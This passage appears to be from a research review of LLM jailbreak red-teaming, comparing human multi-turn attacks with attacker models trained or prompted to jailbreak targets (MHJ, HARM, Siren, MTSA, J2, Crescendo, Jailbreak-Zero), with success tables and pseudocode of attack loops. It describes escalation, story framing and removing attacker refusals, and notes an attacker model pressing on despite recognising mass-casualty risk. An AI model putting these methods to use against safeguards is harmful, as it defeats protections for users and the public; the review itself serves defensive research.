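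The 1.7% is an optimistic estimate of robustness because the test attacks came from the same process as the training data. Against templates that people had written independently, the success rate was 14.0%, still a large improvement on 66.0%. This suggests that the model learned something more general than WildTeaming's style. All of these tests used fixed prompts, so they don't show how the model would resist an attacker who kept searching for new ones or worked over several turns.

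### Whether public users resemble experts

Jiang and colleagues warn that their sources may not include all the tactics real users employ. The collection is even less likely to represent experts, mainly because it includes only single-turn conversations and so leaves out multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo. Splitting an attack into tactics also loses its timing, including how a tester uses one reply to plan the next message, as Microsoft's red team did.

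The selection process introduces other biases. The collection includes only conversations that the moderation tool flagged, so it would miss any attack subtle enough that neither the prompt nor the reply was flagged. The prompts also only had to work on a lightly protected model, a much lower standard than a professional tester faces. Finally, many of the published examples involve sexual role-play or insults, and tactics that suit those goals may be less useful for getting instructions for a cyberattack.

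On the other hand, thousands of users with different aims may stumble on ideas that a small expert team would miss. The "Do Anything Now" templates, which people wrote deliberately as jailbreaks, contain about 6.6 tactics each, hardly more than the 6.3 in the users' prompts. The comparison is rough because the number of tactics is a poor measure of their quality, and the people who wrote the templates weren't necessarily experts.

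Neither team directly compared public tactics with expert ones. A suitable experiment would give the same attacker model an equal number of tactics from each source, and keep the requests and number of attempts the same. It would also need a control without human tactics, since a capable attacker model may already be able to produce most of the tactics in either collection.

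## Attacker models trained on human conversations

Researchers can train an attacker model to write the person's side of whole human jailbreak conversations, instead of splitting those conversations into tactics. This requires recorded conversations from skilled attackers. The best-known public collection comes from Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing to AI developers.

### The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks study

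By 2024, several new defences had brought the success rates of automated attacks close to zero. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether these defences also worked against skilled people who could keep talking to the model. Most of their red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. The red-teamers had black-box access through an ordinary chat window and could choose between three settings for how random the replies were.

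The targets were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, each with a different defence. RR disrupts the model's internal activity when it begins to produce something harmful. CYGNET, a closed system from the company Gray Swan AI, uses the same idea. LAT trains the model to resist disturbances to its internal activity. DERTA trains it to stop and refuse at any point in a reply.

For each of 240 HarmBench requests, one red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to attempt a jailbreak. If that attempt was only partly successful, a second red-teamer started from scratch without seeing it. A reviewer checked every claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer made one more attempt, which a second reviewer checked. GPT-4o then screened the approved attacks and rejected 6% to 12% of them, depending on the defence.

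| Attack | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| At least one of six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% (cited) |
| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 0% (cited) |
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% | 0% (cited) |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.8% | 0.0% | 34.2% | – |
| AutoDAN | 0.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 0% (cited) |

On the three open defences, the experts' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. Li and colleagues took the zero success rates for automated attacks on CYGNET from its developers' paper. They advise against comparing these directly with the human result because the developers may have used different settings.

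GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN both start from jailbreaks that people wrote, so the table doesn't simply compare people with software. Against RR, GPTFuzzer succeeded on two of the 240 requests and AutoDAN on one, and neither succeeded on any against LAT. The old jailbreaks almost always failed against these two defences, even after hundreds of mutations, while people writing new attacks broke both defences most of the time. DERTA was much weaker against both programs.

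Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as "a declaration that human red teaming is superior". Each automated attack had to fit into a single prompt, but the experts could use several turns, and about 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one. The study left out Crescendo, the closest automated equivalent, because its code was not yet public. It therefore can't show how much of the experts' advantage came from being human and how much came from having a conversation.

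The budgets differed too. The people had a time limit but could send as many messages as they liked, while the programs had a limited number of steps. Li and colleagues say the human attacks cost orders of magnitude more. But the checks were stricter for human attacks, since two people and GPT-4o had to agree that an attack had succeeded, compared with one person and GPT-4o for automated attacks.

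Successful attacks took an average of 12.6 minutes against DERTA, 13.9 against RR, 16.5 against CYGNET and 17.3 against LAT. Li and colleagues observe that these times don't follow the success rates, since RR was the hardest to break but had the second-shortest time. But the averages exclude failed attacks. If each failure had used one person's full half hour, the working time per success would be about 17 minutes for DERTA, 27 for LAT, 29 for CYGNET and 42 for RR, which ranks the defenses in the same order as the success rates.

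A second experiment used a model that had undergone machine unlearning, which was meant to remove its dangerous knowledge about biology. The red-teamers had no training in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so they worked without a time limit for 240 hours in total. They beat the combined automated attacks by 25.6 points on 43 questions, but succeeded less often than against any of the HarmBench defences. The researchers suspect that attackers may need expertise in the subject to recover very technical material.

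### The released conversations

The resulting dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), contains 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations, or about five per conversation. Each conversation comes with its main tactic, the time it took, the randomness setting, and a comment in which the red-teamer explains the design and mentions other ideas they tried. Researchers can apply to Li and colleagues for access under a non-commercial licence.

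MHJ lacks data that matters for training. It contains only successful attacks, and the researchers removed the target models' replies and many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The success rates in the table above imply 685 successful HarmBench attacks, so at least 148 are missing from the dataset. The attacks may also not be entirely human-written, since one red-teamer reported using another chatbot to write material for the target.

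Li and colleagues suggest using MHJ to fine-tune automated attackers. A literature search in October 2026 found no attacker trained on it, though one may exist. Other researchers have reused the conversations without training on them. *M2S* (2025), for example, describes how to convert each conversation into a single structured prompt, and reports higher success rates for these prompts than for the original conversations. Some tactics worked better as single prompts, but others depended on the multi-turn format.

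### From a conversation to training examples

Imitation training is supervised fine-tuning on the red-teamer's messages. At each turn, the model receives the goal and the conversation so far, and learns to produce the message the red-teamer sent next. If the bookshop tester needed three messages to get the murderer's name, her conversation would provide three training examples.

| What the attacker model receives | What it learns to write |
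| --- | --- |
| The goal | A question about the author's other novels |
| The goal, the first message and its reply | A remark that her reading group has finished the book |
| The goal, two messages and their replies | A request for discussion questions on the last chapter |

If *g* is the goal, *q*ₜ is the person's message at turn *t* and *r*ₜ is the target's reply, training minimises

loss = −Σₜ log *P*(*q*ₜ | *g*, *q*₁, *r*₁, …, *q*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁)

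The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the messages the person sent. The same transcript could train an ordinary assistant if the loss were summed over the replies instead.

The formula also shows why the missing replies in MHJ matter. Without them, an attacker model can learn which message tends to follow another, but not how the red-teamer reacted to a refusal or a half-answer. Replaying the prompts against the three open defences would probably produce similar replies where the red-teamer had set the randomness to zero. With more random settings, the new replies might not fit the next human message.

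Imitation treats every recorded message as equally worth copying. Preference training adds a comparison, usually as a second stage. The model receives two possible messages for the same point in a conversation, one marked as better, *y*⁺, and one as worse, *y*⁻. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(*P*(*y*⁺) / *P*₀(*y*⁺)) − log(*P*(*y*⁻) / *P*₀(*y*⁻))])

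Here *P*₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model saved before this stage, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how much changes in probability affect the loss. At the start, *P* equals *P*₀, so the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, making the better message ten times as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely would reduce the loss to 0.49. What the attacker learns depends heavily on who or what decides which message is better.

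### An attacker cloned from crowdworkers

The search found an attacker trained directly on a large set of human attacks, but crowdworkers wrote those attacks. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the 38,961 conversations that Ganguli and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. They call their system HARM.

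In testing, the attacker started from 2,000 opening questions, most or all of them written by GPT-3.5, and talked to six target models for five rounds. A separate model scored the safety of each reply. Average safety fell with every round for four of the targets, but fell and then rose for Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. The scores are somewhat noisy because the scoring model picked the safer of two replies only 72.5% of the time on a standard test.

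Zhang and colleagues then trained the attacker further for particular targets. At each turn it wrote several candidate messages, the target answered all of them, and the researchers kept the message that got the least safe reply as a new training example. This lets the attacker learn approaches that the people it copied did not use. But selecting messages only by the immediate reply can discard a harmless-looking message that would have made a later one more effective. *There are Levels to It* (2025) similarly criticises HARM for not optimising for a future goal.

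The crowdworkers who produced the human data varied greatly in skill, and the collection includes attacks that failed. A model trained to imitate all of it learns to copy weak attacks as faithfully as strong ones. The falling safety scores show that the clone can make a conversation less safe, but they don't show whether it attacks as well as the people it imitates.

### Siren

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Siren*, describe Scale's study as the closest earlier work and set out to automate what its red-teamers did. They wrote a small set of demonstrations by hand rather than using the Scale conversations, but they don't say how many they wrote. Each demonstration breaks a harmful goal into a few less obviously harmful questions, using one of two strategies. One moves from the general topic to questions about prevention and then towards the goal, while the other places the goal inside a story.

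A language model then wrote similar sequences for other goals, and people helped filter them. GPT-4o, as a stand-in target, answered the questions in order, while a model judged whether each reply was harmful. If one was, the questions up to that point became training examples. Zhao and Zhang reasoned that attacks that worked on a strong model would also work on weaker ones. The final training data covered 255 goals.

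The attacker models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate these questions. They then went through preference training, in which the "worse" messages came from Baichuan-13B, a less capable model whose output was often badly formatted or not in English. An attacker trained on these pairs mainly learns to avoid incompetent messages, and learns much less about why one plausible attack works and another fails.

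Zhao and Zhang tested each stage on 50 requests, using Mistral 7B as the attacker and training data from both strategies.

| Training of the attacker | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64% | 24% | 12% | 2% |
| Imitation only | 68% | 58% | 68% | 10% |
| Preference only | 52% | 48% | 18% | 12% |
| Both | 86% | 86% | 70% | 28% |

Imitation accounted for almost all of the improvement against GPT-4o, while improvement against the other targets took both imitation and preference training. But when the attacker learned only the prevention strategy, adding preference training lowered its success rate against Qwen from 76% to 54%. Each request counts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little.

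These success rates also depend on a lenient judge. Zhao and Zhang asked GPT-4 only whether a reply contained anything potentially harmful, not whether it achieved the attacker's goal. They also compared Siren with ActorAttack, a multi-turn method in which GPT-4o writes the attacks without extra training. Siren's Mistral attacker was ahead on GPT-4o (70% to 60%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (88% to 58%), but far behind on Llama 3 8B (30% to 53%) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (24% to 54%). On StrongREJECT, a benchmark with more detailed scoring, the two were close on all six targets.

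The Mistral attacker succeeded on 34% of requests against GPT-4o and 44% against Gemini when trained only on the prevention strategy, and on 66% and 88% when trained only on the story strategy. The success rate against both models roughly doubled with the choice of strategy, which gives some idea of how much the human contribution matters. But people chose both strategies, so the comparison doesn't show how well the attacker would do without human ideas.

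The attacker's size made little difference. Against Llama 3 8B, a Qwen attacker with half a billion parameters succeeded on 26.5% of requests and one with 7 billion on 30.0%. Panfilov and colleagues found that general capability had a strong effect, but their attackers worked from instructions. Imitating a short, fixed pattern of questions probably requires less ability than planning an attack. In one case study, Siren seemed to go beyond copying when it combined the two strategies in a single conversation, which none of its training examples did.

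### MTSA and MART

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA* (Multi-Turn Safety Alignment), trained an attacker and its target against each other, mainly to make the target safer. The human contribution was again small. The researchers sorted existing multi-turn attacks into four kinds, including role-play and splitting up a request, and wrote a few examples of each. Every attack message in the examples comes with a written thought that reviews the conversation and plans the next step.

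They synthesised 400 training examples from these. They trained attackers to imitate either all 400 or only the 200, 100 or 50 that least resembled each other, then ran one round of further training. The attacker that started with 100 gave the best balance of harmfulness and variety. More imitation data did not always help, perhaps because near-duplicates push the attacker towards a few familiar moves.

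In each of three rounds, Guo and colleagues sampled 600 harmful goals, and the attacker talked to the target for up to five turns. At some points they had the attacker write alternative messages and continued the conversation from each. A scoring system rated the end of each conversation for harmfulness and variety, and they used the best and worst versions as a preference pair. A harmless-looking message could therefore count as the better one if it led to a harmful reply later, which HARM's turn-by-turn selection does not allow. The worse messages were also the attacker's own less successful attempts, so they are more informative than Siren's.

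The table shows success rates on 200 requests, where a reply had to get the highest of five harmfulness scores from GPT-4o.

| Attacker | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Zephyr 7B | Average of six targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RedQueen (best other method on average) | 63.0% | 58.5% | 53.0% | 57.5% | 53.4% |
| MTSA after one round | 64.5% | 65.0% | 54.5% | 67.0% | 58.1% |
| MTSA after three rounds | 72.0% | 66.5% | 56.0% | 74.5% | 63.9% |

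The extra rounds helped most against GPT-3.5 and the open models. On GPT-4o and Claude, they added 1.5 points, or three requests. The requests came from AdvBench, which also supplied 317 of the 2,073 training goals, so the attacker may have been trained on some of them.

The attacker did poorly in long conversations. Its average harmfulness score rose from 2.56 in the first turn to 3.49 in the third, then fell to 2.15 by the eighth. Guo and colleagues explain that they designed the strategy to work in the first few turns. A red-teamer who fails after five messages can try a different approach, but this model had little training in doing so.

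After three rounds of training, the MTSA attacker's success rate against the target, Zephyr, fell from 74.5% to 23.5%. The success rate of ActorAttack, which was not used in the training, fell from 43.5% to 12.5%. MART, an earlier method, also alternates between training an attacker and a target, but Guo and colleagues note that it handles only single-turn attacks. A version of Zephyr trained with MART still failed on 48.5% of the MTSA attacks. That comparison favours MTSA, since its target had been trained against the same attacker. On BeaverTails, a separate safety dataset, the difference was smaller, at 15.5% for MART and 11.5% for MTSA.

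### How much of the data is human

Of these attackers, only HARM learned from complete human conversations.

| Attacker | What people wrote | What models wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HARM | The attack messages in 38,961 conversations | The replies, and the attacker's later training examples |
| Siren | A small, uncounted set of demonstrations using two strategies | The other question sequences, all the replies, and the worse messages for preference training |
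| MTSA | A few examples of each of four kinds of attack | The 400 synthesised examples, of which the final version used 100, and all later conversations |

Siren and MTSA therefore test whether a model can apply a few human ideas to many goals, not whether it can learn an expert's skill from many transcripts. Guo and colleagues admit that their data still relies on manual templates, and that the attacker can't exceed the coverage and quality of the starting set.

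None of this shows how much the human examples contributed. Siren's main comparison removes the training, and one of MTSA's comparisons removes the written thoughts. The October 2026 search found no experiment that removes only the human data.

Such an experiment is necessary because fine-tuning on attacks has effects unrelated to human skill. In particular, it can stop the attacker model from refusing to help. Llama 3 8B was useless as an attacker for PAIR because it wouldn't write jailbreak prompts, but after Siren's training it reached 88% against Gemini. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) lists two purposes for its imitation stage, relaxing the model's safety constraints and teaching it the output format. Attacks that a model invented without human examples might serve both purposes just as well.

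Some newer systems use imitation only to prepare the attacker for reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own successes. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) describes a first stage that uses about 2,000 generated examples based on existing jailbreak strategies, and *SEMA-Auto* (2026) also starts from synthetic data.

### What a transcript leaves out

A collection of successful attacks doesn't show what the attacker tried and abandoned. Scale's red-teamers could go back to an earlier point in a conversation and branch off, so even a successful transcript may omit several failed attempts. Siren's data has the same gap, since it includes only sequences that ended in a harmful reply. Such data contains few examples of recovering from a mistake, so an attacker model trained on it has little to imitate once its own messages lead the conversation in a direction that no human transcript covers.

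*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that failures are valuable, though its attacker works from instructions and had no special training. When a message fails to increase a risk score, the program deletes the exchange from the target's view of the conversation, but the attacker keeps a short note of what it tried and why it failed. Against GPT-4o, a smaller attacker with these notes succeeded on 36.7% of HarmBench requests in five runs, while the best of three earlier multi-turn methods reached 15.6% with a larger attacker. The researchers then removed parts of the system and found that most of the gain came from remembering the rejected turns.

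Data containing only successful jailbreaks also doesn't show which messages mattered. A model trained to imitate a five-message jailbreak learns to copy all five messages, even if three of them did nothing. *MJ* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method for this problem that assigns credit to each turn separately, because some messages only become useful several turns later.

The transcript doesn't record the red-teamer's private reasoning either. Two people might send the same innocent question, one to build trust and the other to find out which words trigger a refusal, and their next messages would differ. Guo and colleagues found that removing the written thoughts from their training data made the attacks noticeably less harmful. In *Jailbreak-R1*, instructing a model to think first did not help, which suggests that the thoughts need to be part of the training. In both cases, models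 wrote most or all of the thoughts. Scale's conversations include the red-teamers' own comments, which could serve the same purpose, although they were written for a submission form and not as a running record. J2, a later method, gives a capable model written descriptions of the experts' strategies instead of the transcripts.

Adapting to a new target may be the hardest skill to learn from transcripts. In an optional survey, Scale's red-teamers described changing their approach for each defence. RR produced gibberish after certain words, and one such reply ruined the rest of the conversation, so they worked slowly and avoided those words. They could often persuade DERTA to comply after it refused. One red-teamer found that LAT was almost immune to a tactic they had relied on against CYGNET, then found another that worked. An attacker model trained only on this person's CYGNET transcripts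 would have learned the first tactic but had no example of switching to another.

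## Attacker models given experts' written strategies

An expert can also write out an attack strategy for a language model to carry out. The bookshop tester might write a short plan that tells the attacker model to show it has read the book, talk about its themes, and ask about the last chapter only once the assistant is discussing the plot freely. The model could follow this plan for ten thousand novels, writing different messages for each, without special training.

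The attacker model still has to find themes that suit each book, judge when to move on, and decide what to do after a refusal. When such an attack succeeds, the cause could be the expert's idea, the model's skill, or just the number of attempts, since software can keep trying until something works.

### Crescendo and GOAT

Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in 2024, automates a single strategy. The attacker model starts with harmless messages and moves towards the harmful request in small steps, building each message on the target's earlier replies. If the target refuses, the attacker revises its message.

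The gradual approach works because refusal training is most reliable when one message makes the harmful aim obvious. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that by the time the request becomes explicit, the target may already have accepted part of the framing or written some of the material leading up to it.

In GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), also from 2024, Pavlova and colleagues give a general-purpose model descriptions of several known attacks. The model plans which ones to use as the conversation develops.

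### How J2 works

*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of written expert strategies. It comes from Scale AI, which also produced the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks study, and describes J2, a method that turns leading commercial models into attackers. These models normally refuse to help with jailbreaking, so a human expert first had to get the attacker model to cooperate. Scale AI keeps the prompts for that step private to prevent misuse.

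The attacker then receives some general advice on jailbreaking, which is the same for every request, and works through the following procedure:

```
for each harmful request:
    for strategy in [attacker's own choice, then eight from experts]:
        history = empty
        repeat up to 10 times:
            plan = attacker's plan, based on strategy and history
            conversation = attacker talks to target
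            report = feedback judge's assessment of conversation
            debrief = attacker's review of its own attempt
            if attacker gives itself full marks and sees no way to improve:
                go to next request
            add plan, conversation, report and debrief to history
```

The attacker has access to the full history, including its earlier failures, but the target receives only the messages in the current conversation, so each attempt looks like a new chat. After each conversation, GPT-4o acts as the feedback judge, listing what a complete success would have required and checking whether the target's replies contain it. The attacker uses this report to score itself out of five and decide whether another attempt could do better.

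Some debriefs contain the kind of reasoning that transcripts of human attacks leave out. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that in several attempts it had backed off just as the target began to engage. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it needed to ask more directly.

When the attacker model moves to a new strategy, the program erases the record of its previous attempts. Nothing the model learns about one harmful request carries over to the next. Panfilov and colleagues point out that human red-teamers do apply what they discover on one request to others.

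Kritz and colleagues chose the settings by trial and error. Most attackers needed at least six cycles to be useful, but this doesn't show how much the record of failures helped, because a longer run also gives the attacker more attempts. Conversations of six turns suited Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three turns suited Gemini 1.5 Pro. In longer conversations, the attackers drifted into chatting about something other than the goal. The researchers also tried giving the attacker the whole list of strategies to choose from, much as GOAT does, but this worked less well than assigning one strategy at a time.

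J2 also creates a new risk, because anyone who can get a model to cooperate as an attacker no longer has to work out a separate jailbreak for each harmful request. The target can even be a copy of the attacker. Kritz and colleagues found their attackers very aggressive. In one debrief, Gemini acknowledged that the information it was seeking could lead to widespread loss of life, then planned to push further. It had been told, truthfully, that this was safety research, but the researchers warn against running such an attacker on a target that has internet access or can execute code.

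### Results on HarmBench

The main test used 200 HarmBench requests. OpenAI's o3 scored the results because the researchers found that it agreed with human judgements better than GPT-4o did. The attackers never saw o3's scores, and a conversation counted as a success only if o3 gave it the top mark. Under the scoring instructions, o3 also had to exclude harms that depend on fictional things and fail any attacker that faked a comment from a judge. These precautions are sensible because an attacker could read up to ninety of the feedback judge's reports on a single request.

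The table combines results from the February and May 2025 versions of the paper. The figures for the first four methods come from earlier publications, so their judges and budgets differ. Best-of-N sends the target very large numbers of randomly altered prompts, and bijection learning teaches the target an invented code during the conversation.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
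| PAIR | 39.0% | 3.0% |
| ActorAttack | 84.5% | 66.5% |
| Best-of-N | 88.7% | 78.0% |
| Bijection learning | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| J2 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (February) | 91.0% | 14.5% |
| J2 with Gemini 1.5 Pro (February) | 93.0% | 24.0% |
| J2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (May) | 97.5% | – |
| J2 with o3 (May) | – | 60.5% |

(Scale AI's online summary swaps the two February figures for GPT-4o.)

J2's best-known result is its 97.5% success rate against GPT-4o. Kritz and colleagues say this matches expert human red-teamers, who attacked GPT-4o using the same procedure as in the 2024 study. The match is not very informative, because GPT-4o was easy to jailbreak. Against a target that complies with nearly every request, competent and brilliant attackers will both score close to 100%.

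The budgets also differed. An attacker that used all nine strategies for ten cycles each would hold 90 conversations about a single request. At six turns per conversation, that is 540 messages, far more than a person could write in a few half-hour attempts. J2 had another small advantage because the researchers had chosen the settings using GPT-4o as the target and 50 of the same 200 requests.

Differences between the attackers are clearer on harder targets. In the February version, Kritz and colleagues also tested J2 on RR, the defended Llama model that human experts had jailbroken on about half of the requests. They concluded that attackers like J2 come closest to people when the safeguards are weak, and that algorithmic attacks do better when the safeguards are strong. J2 was also weaker against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the best J2 attacker succeeded on 121 of the 200 requests, well behind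 bijection learning and best-of-N, although both did worse than J2 on GPT-4o.

### What the expert strategies added

Kritz and colleagues found that attackers' success rates rose when the experts' strategies were added to the attackers' own. The researchers were surprised by how much the human strategies helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet against a newer target, o4-mini. The best attacker against o4-mini was o3, closely followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a preliminary test on 50 requests, the attackers also found more jailbreaks as they worked through more of the list.

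These gains are hard to interpret because an attacker tried the expert strategies only on requests where its own had failed, and it kept all its earlier successes. Its success rate therefore could not fall. Even eight useless strategies would probably have raised it, because each one came with up to ten more conversations.

If the experts' ideas were useless and every conversation had the same small, independent chance of success, repetition alone could still have a large effect.

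| Chance per conversation | After 10 conversations | After 90 conversations | Apparent gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| 2% | 18% | 84% | 66 points |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 points |

The real effect of repetition is almost certainly smaller, because the requests left over after the first ten conversations are mostly the hard ones. But each new strategy also starts with an empty history, which could increase the effect by freeing an attacker from a bad idea it had spent ten cycles refining. A fresh start would help in this way whether or not the new strategy was any good.

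The comparison can also understate what people contributed. The attacker's "own" strategies came after general advice from experts, so the first stage was never free of human ideas. (Jailbreak-Zero, by contrast, is designed to work without human strategies.)

A better experiment would take the requests on which the attacker's own strategy had failed and continue in three separate ways:

| Continuation | What the attacker receives at each of eight restarts |
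| --- | --- |
| Expert strategies | A different strategy written by an expert |
| Plain restarts | The original instruction to choose its own strategy |
| Model-written strategies | A different strategy that the attacker wrote in advance |

Each continuation would use the same judges, number of cycles and number of turns. Comparing expert strategies with plain restarts would show what the written strategies add beyond extra attempts. Comparing expert strategies with model-written ones would show whether expertise matters or whether any eight different ideas would work as well.

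Suppose an attacker jailbreaks 120 of 200 requests on its own and 160 after trying the expert strategies, but would have reached 150 with plain restarts. The expert strategies then account for only 5 of the 20 percentage points gained. Those five points are ten requests, a difference that chance could easily produce, so the experiment would need several runs.

It should also record which kinds of attack succeed. Expert strategies could be useful even if plain restarts reached the same success rate, because they might reveal weaknesses that the attacker model's usual approach misses.

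### One strategy repeated or many strategies

*MT-JailBench* comes closest to this control. Zhang and colleagues split five multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the strategy, the method of writing messages, and the rules for retrying or starting again. They could then swap one part while keeping the others fixed.

One experiment compared Crescendo's single strategy with a pool of strategies that a language model had written for another attack, XTeaming. Both attacks used the same rules for revising messages and restarting. The Crescendo attacker repeated its strategy with a high randomness setting, so each run took a different course. XTeaming used a new strategy for every run. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs. XTeaming improved more slowly but ended at roughly the same rate.

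This suggests that a good part of J2's gain might have come from restarts alone. But the experiment is an imperfect substitute for the missing control. People devised Crescendo's strategy, while no expert wrote the ones in XTeaming's pool, so the result could equally mean that one good human strategy works as well as a whole pool of machine-made ones. The two attacks also write their messages differently, and Crescendo's way of writing them did better in a separate test, which may have made up for its lack of variety. The attacks may also have exposed different weaknesses despite their equal success rates.

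Zhang and colleagues swapped the other parts and found that the method of writing messages mattered most. When they replaced Crescendo's message writer with those of the other attacks, the success rate fell substantially. Changing the rules for revising messages and restarting had more moderate effects. Crescendo and XTeaming, the two strongest attacks, both write each message in response to the conversation so far, while the other three plan their messages in advance.

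The same study shows that comparisons of strategies can easily mislead. Zhang and colleagues first ran each attack on 159 HarmBench requests with the settings from its original paper, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target, and scored it with its own judge. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges with no restarts, and counted a success only when three judges agreed.

| Attack | GPT-4o, original settings | GPT-4o, equal limits and three judges | GPT-5, original settings | GPT-5, equal limits and three judges |
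| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

On GPT-4o, Crescendo moved from fourth place to first. On GPT-5, it moved from last to second, and Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 11.3%. Most of Foot-in-the-Door's original score came from a lenient judge. With the original budget, its success rate on GPT-4o dropped from 86.8% to 17.6% once all three judges had to agree. ActorBreaker depended more on its budget. The tighter limits alone cut its success rate on GPT-4o from 64.8% to 30.8%, because it normally switches to a new approach when one fails.

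J2 was not among the attacks, but its design also depends on a large budget. It can restart eight times and hold up to 90 conversations, so a limit of ten exchanges would leave o3 with five two-turn conversations per request and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with only one full six-turn conversation. Nobody knows how J2 would rank under that limit. A low rank would mean that its high success rate depends heavily on persistence, but J2 would still be useful to developers testing a new model, who can often send hundreds of messages per request.

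Zhang and colleagues also combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with XTeaming's rules for revising and restarting. The combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 target models, and beat Crescendo by more than 20 percentage points on several of them. They scored this test with only one judge, though results from that kind of judge had changed least when they required judges to agree.

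### How much the attacker model matters

The same written strategy can produce very different results depending on which model uses it. Panfilov and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they ran the same attacks, including Crescendo, with 22 attacker models of widely varying ability. They first removed the attackers' refusal training so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of ability.

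They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and found a rank correlation of at least 0.84 between attackers' scores and their average success rates. They then modelled how success depends on the gap between the two models. If *a* is the attacker's score as a fraction and *t* is the target's, the gap is

δ = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

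and the median trend across most of their targets predicts the success rate *s* from

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62. The formula predicts it would succeed on 68% of requests against a target that scored 0.40, 31% against one with the same score as the attacker, and 5% against one that scored 0.85. These rates are for the best of the four attack methods, with up to 25 attempts per request. Individual targets can differ a lot from the trend, and the researchers excluded Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B from it because they were much more resistant than expected from their exam scores.

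One strategy can look better than another because it was tested with a stronger attacker model. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker. When they gave every method the same attackers and the same number of queries, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP, although it did better on the more resistant targets. *MT-JailBench* ranked Crescendo highly but compared it only with other multi-turn attacks, so the two results are consistent. Differences in attacker strength also cast doubt on PAIR's low scores in the J2 comparison, because those scores came from earlier papers, and studies of PAIR have typically used much weaker attacker models than J2 did.

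Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of the exam, including psychology, than with their scores on the scientific and technical parts. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that jailbreaking draws on the same understanding of people as persuasion. The evidence is weak because capable models do well in almost every subject, and answering exam questions about psychology is different from persuading someone.

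A better feedback judge mattered less than a better attacker. In tests of PAIR with two small attacker models, stronger judges were better at identifying the most promising prompt, but they hardly changed the success rate after 25 attempts when every attempt was counted. Feedback may matter more in J2, where a capable attacker uses a detailed report to plan its next attempt.

In line with the general trend, J2's best success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 24.0% to 60.5% between February and May 2025. The experts still supplied eight strategies, but the attackers were newer models with stronger reasoning. The scoring judge also changed, which may explain some of the increase.

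But a model with a high exam score isn't always a good attacker. In Kritz and colleagues' preliminary tests, GPT-4o was willing to take part but wrote surprisingly poor attacks, perhaps because the instructions didn't suit it. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed because it often agreed to help and then went back to refusing a few messages later. The October version succeeded on nearly all of the 50 requests. A red team that wants to reuse written strategies therefore has to test each new attacker model for willingness as well as skill.

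## Attackers that start without human strategies

To measure what human strategies add to an attack, researchers need an attacker that works without those strategies. In the bookshop example, such an attacker would know the rule against revealing endings, but would have to find its own way around it without being told about reading groups or discussion questions.

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, come closest to starting without human strategies. They give an attacker model only a harmful request, or a policy that defines a category of forbidden content. They instruct it to think about ways past the target's safeguards, summarise its strategy and write a prompt, but they don't name any tactics. Most other recent systems start with more help, such as a library of published attacks.

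### Many prompts instead of many revisions

Where PAIR keeps revising one prompt, Jailbreak-Zero writes a large number of prompts independently and discards nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues used the following procedure on 200 HarmBench requests:

```
for each harmful request:
    prompts = 1,000 written by attacker model
    for each prompt:
        replies = 5 from each of two small open models
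        score = number of replies judged harmful (0 to 10)
    send the 30 highest-scoring prompts to target
    success = at least one harmful reply from target
```

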